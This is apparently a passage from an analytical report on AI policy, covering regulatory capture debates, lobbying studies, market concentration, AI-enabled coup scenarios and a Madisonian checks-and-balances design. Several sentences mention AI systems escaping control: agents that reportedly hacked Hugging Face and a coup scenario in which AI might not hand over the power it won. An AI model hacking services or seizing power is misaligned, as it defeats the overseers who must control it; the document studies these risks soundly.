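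Dario Amodei answered Sacks a week later. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because start-ups that build products on Claude are not competitors, and Anthropic could profit from them while supporting rules that hurt companies training rival models. The revenue threshold is a better answer, since it protects even direct competitors until they are large. Anthropic's behaviour in 2024 also fits Stigler's theory badly. It asked California to drop a planned agency and to limit pre-harm enforcement, whereas a company trying to shut out newcomers would want a strong regulator and expensive licences.

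Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own business, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Sacks was also a venture investor. That does not make him wrong, but to establish capture under Carpenter's standard, he would have to show that Anthropic's warnings had made state laws worse for the public.

### The charge that safety talk prevents regulation

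*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety techniques to steer legislators towards voluntary rules. One of its examples is testing models for dangerous abilities, which developers present as rigorous enough for their own safety frameworks. But when governments consider binding rules, companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI did so in 2023, and Amodei wrote in his 2024 response to SB 1047 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

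Companies and governments pay for more research, which makes voluntary frameworks look more scientific and a law seem less urgent. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop an uncontrolled one.

Other techniques may let a company avoid an existing law. Privacy laws mostly protect information about real people, so a developer that trains a model on artificial records can argue that the laws do not apply, even if it used real records to produce the artificial ones. Companies can also seek exemptions for models released in a particular way. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law partially exempts it.

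Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques protect no one, and their argument does not show that companies are insincere about the state of the science. Anthropic's later trouble with its own tests suggests that Amodei's warning was accurate as well as convenient. The charge would be stronger if developers kept saying it was too early for binding rules even as the tests improved, but Amodei now wants a binding federal law.

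Much of the industry is harder to defend. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that the government had already let industry expertise guide its approach to AI. It complains in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that large parts of the industry still fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

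### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Tobacco and oil companies funded research that served their interests, and they used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Oil companies also sat on academic boards, advised on courses and leased university land. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes similar ties in AI. Companies sponsor doctoral students and conferences, including some on the harms of algorithms, and pay high salaries to professors who still publish under their university's name.

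In one respect, academics depend more on AI companies than they did on tobacco companies. A scientist could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but a researcher who wants to examine a closed model needs its developer to provide access and often computing power.

The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker on the question of danger. Long after the evidence was strong, tobacco companies publicly denied that their products killed people. Several AI developers publicize the dangers of their products, and nobody has evidence of deaths from frontier models comparable to the evidence on smoking. A call for more research on AI may therefore be a reasonable response to ignorance, though it may also be a delaying tactic.

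Birhane and colleagues also tried to map how capture happens. They searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justification for industry's position in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. These counts reflect what journalists chose to report. They also include disputed interpretations of copyright and labour law, and a company can break a law without having captured regulators or lawmakers. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

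They nonetheless call for emergency measures. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists some remedies they draw from campaigns against other industries, including binding rules for contacts between companies and officials. Such rules would be useful even if nobody had yet captured AI policy, because they would give later investigators better records.

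### What interviews and Senate hearings show

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the main fight over SB 1047. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly American. They did not contact anyone who was then working for a company developing general-purpose models.

The interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and said which mattered in AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in ten. Nine interviews covered companies' control of the information officials receive. Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

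Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about the excessive rules that Sacks later blamed on Anthropic. The numbers show how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how well it worked, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office and appointed investors to run AI policy.

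In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to develop it to protect American values.

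Some senators also repeated witnesses' claims without their caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The evidence that senators learned these ideas from the witnesses is uneven. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but only eight of the 21 have that label alone in her table. Another five had mixed or former ties to the industry, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

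The hearings are also hard to connect to a policy. Altman asked for licences in May 2023, as Stigler would expect of an established company. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of powerful models, but Congress never passed the proposal.

### What companies write to regulators

American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on the rules they propose. A company might exploit this by sending so much technical material that officials come to depend on it, a danger the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 40 dockets (the public files of proposed rules and requests for information) from 10 federal agencies.

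The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They adjusted for comment length when comparing commenters. In the table, a value of 1 is the rate at which businesses cited each kind of source.

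| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8 | 1.2 |

Businesses cited less evidence than every group except individuals, the opposite of what one would expect under information capture. Trade associations partly made up for this by citing far more law than the companies they often represent. There was no clear difference between trade associations and businesses in how much they cited research articles, or between businesses and either universities or government bodies in how much they cited law.

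Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, but this figure is based on only 117 citations.

These results are good evidence against the idea that companies simply overwhelm regulators with studies. But Tran and colleagues counted citations, and a developer can tell an agency about its unpublished tests without citing anything. Businesses mostly cited websites, which might contain anything from a technical report to an advertisement. Many of the dockets have not led to a final rule, so nobody can yet say which comments influenced the outcome.

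### Lobbying that leaves no public record

Companies may also influence officials through meetings, phone calls and job offers, which do not appear in public comments. Even a perfect study of those comments would miss Jensen Huang's lobbying of the Trump administration over chip sales to China. A company with such access has less reason to write a detailed comment, so a comment with little detail might even be a sign of influence.

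Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, describe a model in which an industry can get its way without lobbying. An agency proposes a rule, and the industry decides how hard to push for a weaker one. Pushing costs the industry money and also burdens the agency, for example by taking up staff time or leading to a lawsuit. The agency knows this when it writes the proposal.

Suppose the agency would like a rule with a strictness of 10, the industry wants 0, and Congress leaves the agency free to choose. If α measures how expensive lobbying is for the industry and β how much it hurts the agency, the final strictness is 10 − β/(2α), or 0 if that is negative. With α at 1, the model gives these results:

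| Harm to the agency from lobbying (β) | Agency proposes | Industry's lobbying | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the industry lobbies hardest but achieves nothing, because the agency asks for twice the regulation it wants and lets the industry bargain it down. In the last row, the agency is so afraid of a fight that it proposes no regulation, so the industry has nothing to lobby against. Real agencies can't predict lobbying this precisely, but the example shows why spending is a poor measure of influence.

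Spending on AI lobbying has grown. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Established companies can spend far more, as Nvidia reportedly did against the GAIN AI Act, and election donations can be even larger.

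People also move between government and the industry. Trump brought in Sacks and other investors, while many officials have left for the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders.

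France later opposed binding EU rules for models like Mistral's, which makes O's case look like capture, but Germany and Italy opposed them too. A company that hires a former official may gain access to government, or it may just gain knowledge of a subject that few people understand. An official who hopes for such a job may also go easy on a future employer without being asked, and lobbying disclosures would not show it.

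### How to tell capture from persuasion

Officials often need companies' help to understand AI, and a company that changes their minds with good evidence has not captured them. In practice, this kind of persuasion can be hard to distinguish from capture. Groll and O'Halloran cite research suggesting that an agency may have to move closer to an industry's preferences before companies will share what they know. The agency then makes better-informed decisions but becomes less independent.

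Officials persuaded by a company's evidence should be easiest to tell apart from captured officials when that evidence turns out to be wrong. Persuaded officials should then change the policy, while captured officials should keep it and look for another reason. Persuaded officials should also respond to the same argument when it comes from someone with no money or jobs to offer.

Nvidia's exports provide a partial test of whether the industry captured officials or persuaded them. When suspicions of smuggling undermined Huang's assurance that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, the Commerce Department tightened its licensing rules. Officials who had been persuaded would do this, though the department took a year and acted under heavy pressure from Congress.

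The department's approval of chip sales to Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list, is harder to explain. If the department's records show that officials considered the listing and had a security reason to approve the sale, Nvidia may simply have convinced them. The case for capture would be strong if the records show that specialists advised against the sale and their superiors overruled them after hearing from Nvidia but receiving no new evidence.

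## Rival blocs and the concentration of power

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison proposed giving rival officials the power to stop each other and a selfish reason to do so, rather than counting on their virtue to resist pressure. Several writers have asked whether rivalry could restrain the people who control AI in the same way, or whether one company, government or small group could use the technology to escape every check.

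### What makes rivals check each other

Madison was writing about the legislature, the executive and the courts when he said "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president can resist Congress by vetoing a bill, and has a motive to do so if the bill would reduce the president's power.

The method required each department to have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the others and no control over their pay. Madison considered outside safeguards inadequate, so each department also needed real powers to enforce the limits on the others, and these defences had to match the danger of attack. He admitted that the departments could never be equally strong, because the legislature dominates in a republic. He proposed splitting the legislature into two chambers, elected differently, and strengthening the executive. Dividing power between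 the states and the federal government gave citizens a "double security".

AI companies have separate leaders and good reasons to oppose each other, but Anthropic has no constitutional power to veto what Google does. The companies can lobby, sue and fund campaigns against each other, but they do so only when their interests conflict. Trump, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all wanted data centres built quickly, so the resistance came from local residents and voters.

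The companies are also less independent of the government than Madison's rule would require. When Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, he was helping to choose the head of a company his administration regulates. Rivalry between companies can also strengthen the government. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract within hours of Anthropic's refusal. That protected the military from depending on one supplier but made it harder for any supplier to insist on limits.

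### Concentration in the AI market

AI developers rely on the same few suppliers, so the number of developers is a poor guide to how divided the industry is. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but a small group of companies controls the technology underneath. In the paper's example, ChatGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

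A company that sells both cloud computing and models can favour its own models over a customer's. If one factory makes most of the chips, its failure could disrupt the whole economy. Narechania and Sitaraman also fear for democracy, since a few companies could gain great influence over what people read and use their wealth to buy political influence.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits, which usually come after the harm is done. Structural separation would stop a company from owning businesses in two layers, such as a cloud service and a model developer. Nondiscrimination rules would make a company serve its competitors on fair terms, and interoperability rules would help customers switch suppliers. The government could also offer a public alternative, such as its own cloud service. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can replace these measures,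 because anyone who runs a large open model still needs chips and usually a cloud provider.

Some people object that AI changes too fast for rules. Supporters of regulation answer that the models change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, and that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. The AI Now Institute found some support for this in 2025. Two years earlier, challengers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI had seemed ready to disrupt the market. By 2025 the main companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google).

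Companies with financial ties do not always take the same political positions. Google opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic, in which it had invested, gave the amended bill hesitant support. Suppliers in a concentrated market have leverage over developers, but that does not prove they use it to control developers' political positions.

The AI Now Institute trusts public organising more than rivalry between companies. In its roadmap, it urges campaigners to focus on things people notice, such as data centres, prices and wages. It pointed out that free-market and progressive groups both disliked tax breaks for data centres. Voters opposed data centres in the local ballots of November 2026, which suggests that the institute had judged this issue well. It also warns that large technology companies gain from the building boom even if AI disappoints. A crash could therefore ruin some developers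 and leave their suppliers stronger.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Coup plotters normally need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do enough of the work of these people, a refusal would no longer stop the attempt. The plotters might be a head of government, military commanders or the leaders of an AI company.

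According to Audible's *Highlights*, a summary of an interview with Davidson, the Industrial Revolution favoured democracies because countries needed educated and capable citizens to compete. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, might remove that need. Madison considered dependence on the people the main control on a government and called separate departments "auxiliary precautions". If Davidson and his colleagues are right, AI threatens a government's dependence on the people before it threatens the separation of departments.

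The scenario requires far more capable AI than any government has today, and the plotters would probably need it well before everyone else. Competition helps because other companies or agencies with comparable systems might detect a plot and resist it. The plotters would also have too few people to supervise the AI, so they would have to trust it, and it might not hand them the power it won. That risk could make them hesitate, but it would not make an attempt any safer for everyone else.

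Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Somebody would still have to decide which orders it should refuse, especially in cases the law doesn't cover. Anthropic tried to settle part of that question in its Pentagon contract, but a legislature could do so with more authority than a private company.

### The danger from developers

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one. These companies control data centres and models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy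 and infrastructure, but he thinks they could still use their products to manipulate customers' opinions.

Amodei has also said that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few company leaders have gained "almost by accident", Fortune (2026) reported. In his essay, he explains that rivals might not correct this, because each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader may keep extending its lead until nobody can catch up. This "runaway advantage", as he calls it, would destroy the rough equality that Madison's method needs.

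Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control such companies, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies promise not to stockpile military hardware, spread propaganda through their products, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Employees and journalists could then hold a company to its promises. But a company can withdraw or weaken a promise, and a month later Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development.

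Amodei's argument is harder to apply between countries. He worries about any single power gaining control, but he also wants the United States and its democratic allies to become predominant in AI to contain autocracies. That makes sense if the likely alternative is Chinese predominance. But everyone else would have to trust the winning coalition, and Amodei himself fears that democratic governments might turn AI against their own citizens.

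An even balance of power between countries would not necessarily protect the people in them either. Amodei points out that several powers could hold each other off while each represses its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Similarly, on a smaller scale, two companies in the same country may compete fiercely for customers and still agree to oppose a law that would let those customers sue.

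### A Madisonian design for AI

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a system of checks for four actors: people, the state, companies and some AI systems. They count an AI system as an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or has rights. A bank that freezes an account because its fraud detection system flagged a payment is responding to an actor in this sense.

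The four actors compete for five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, authority that others accept as legitimate, and physical force. These are some of the ways in which each actor can check the others:

| | Against the state | Against companies | Against AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Voting, protest | Strikes, lawsuits, buying elsewhere | Refusing to use them |
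| The state | | Regulation, antitrust, taxes | Bans, export controls, forced shutdown |
| Companies | Lobbying, donations, regulatory capture | | Limits on capabilities and training data |
| AI systems | Moving faster than regulators, misinformation | Automating decisions, disrupting markets | |

Since regulatory capture is included, a "check" here means almost any way of influencing another actor, including ways that harm the public. Madison wanted officials to defend their powers because he thought this would protect citizens' rights, but a company capturing its regulator offers citizens no similar protection.

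The "Madisonian architecture" has two layers. In the distributed layer, communities could refuse to have AI systems deployed locally, and public, private and open-source developers would compete. People could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority given to AI would expire unless renewed. The central layer would include oversight bodies with the power to demand evidence, and companies deploying AI would owe duties to the people it affects. AI could not decide some matters, such as criminal sentences or asylum claims. Governments would also build public AI infrastructure so that they and their citizens did not depend entirely on companies.

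Some of these measures would strengthen weaker actors, but they do not solve the problem of unequal power. A town can keep an AI system out of its schools and still have no influence over a developer training a model in another state. Public infrastructure might help citizens resist companies but also give the government more power over citizens. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want authorities to monitor concentration and step in when it passes agreed thresholds, but by then the authorities might be too weak to act against the company. Narechania and Sitaraman's structural separation comes closer to Madison's other remedy, which was to divide the strongest department.

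Treating AI as a fourth actor can also hide who holds power. If a company controls its AI system, the system's influence mostly adds to the company's. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face show that control can fail. Even then, an uncontrolled system is a poor substitute for one of Madison's officials, because it has no office to keep through good conduct.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes a liberal democracy that can already distribute power, and that it leaves open who should answer for harm that AI causes. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall. The design is most useful for finding places where a check is missing.

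### The trusts and other precedents

American antitrust law grew partly out of fear of the trusts, the large business combinations of the late 19th century. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite the 1911 Supreme Court decision upholding the breakup of Standard Oil as an example of the law limiting private power. That decision came 21 years after Congress passed the Sherman Act. An AI developer with a runaway advantage might become too powerful for a court to restrain long before such a case ended.

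Breaking up an AI developer also carries a danger that breaking up an oil company did not, because each new company could copy the same model and race the others to improve it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, having more teams usually makes a disaster more likely. This objection applies less to separating cloud companies from developers, which would divide power without necessarily adding a competitor.

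The Nation's *The Madisonian Impulse Behind Antitrust Law*, written during the Obama administration, connects antitrust to Madison's essay on faction. It argues that breaking up large banks would make it harder for them to organise politically, though it concedes that existing antitrust law could not do this alone. Olson's theory supports the idea, since fifty companies find it harder to act together than five. But two investors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, provided much of Leading the Future's money, and breaking up the developers would not have divided the two men's fortunes.

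Amodei compares Elon Musk's wealth with Rockefeller's, which equalled about 2% of American economic output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. By this measure, private wealth has already passed a historical extreme, but wealth does not reliably bring political control. Musk spent heavily to help Republicans in 2026, and Democrats still won both chambers of Congress. Amodei recommends higher taxes and more philanthropy. Philanthropy would spread money but let donors decide who gets it, so it would do little to spread power.

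Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also admire the "guided competition" of the New Deal, when Franklin Roosevelt's government used antitrust law to preserve a variety of businesses. Roosevelt's earlier recovery programme, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1935, had exempted industries from antitrust law if they followed agreed codes of conduct. That exemption is closer to the antitrust waiver Amodei wants for companies that slow down together, and it carried the same risk that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

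Their comparison with the founders is less convincing. They liken people who want freedom to develop AI, including Andreessen Horowitz, to Thomas Jefferson, who defended local self-government, and researchers who want strong regulation to Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a powerful central government. But in the fight over preemption, Andreessen Horowitz favored federal authority over AI, while many safety campaigners defended the states' power to regulate it.

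### Whether dangerous AI needs a strong central authority

Dividing power could make AI more dangerous if any one developer can cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is then 2% with one developer and almost 10% with five. A single developer might also take more care because nobody could overtake it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, saying that rapid progress may require temporary centralisation to prevent a race to the bottom.

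The calculation covers accidents but leaves out deliberate abuse. Davidson and his colleagues fear that if one authority controlled the only advanced AI, anyone who captured that authority would face no comparable opponent. Madison considered a similar remedy for the oppression of minorities, in which a ruler independent of society would protect them. He called it "a precarious security" because such a ruler might side with the oppressors or turn against everyone.

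Powers meant to be temporary can also last. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend expiry dates and independent boards that can revoke emergency powers. These safeguards work as long as someone outside the central authority can enforce them, but a runaway advantage might leave nobody able to do so.

A government could avoid some of this danger by centralising the power to stop AI projects without taking over the power to build them. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act did this by letting the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model for limited periods. Several companies would still develop AI, and suspending a model would not give officials control of it. But the president can fire the secretary, and so could press the secretary to protect a friendly company or punish a critic. Amodei suggests involving other branches of government in overseeing the most dangerous military uses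 of AI. Similarly, the law could require a court to approve any long suspension.

Madison thought an executive with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Similarly, an official with the power to suspend AI models would face strong commercial pressure not to use it in most cases, and would have the best excuse to misuse it in an emergency.

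Developers would have to accept such limits before one of them became too strong to restrain. Madison thought that even the strong might submit to a government that protects everyone, because they cannot be sure of staying strong. The leading American developers are still close enough to one another for each to worry about the power a rival might gain. A company confident of a permanent lead would have much less reason to accept limits.
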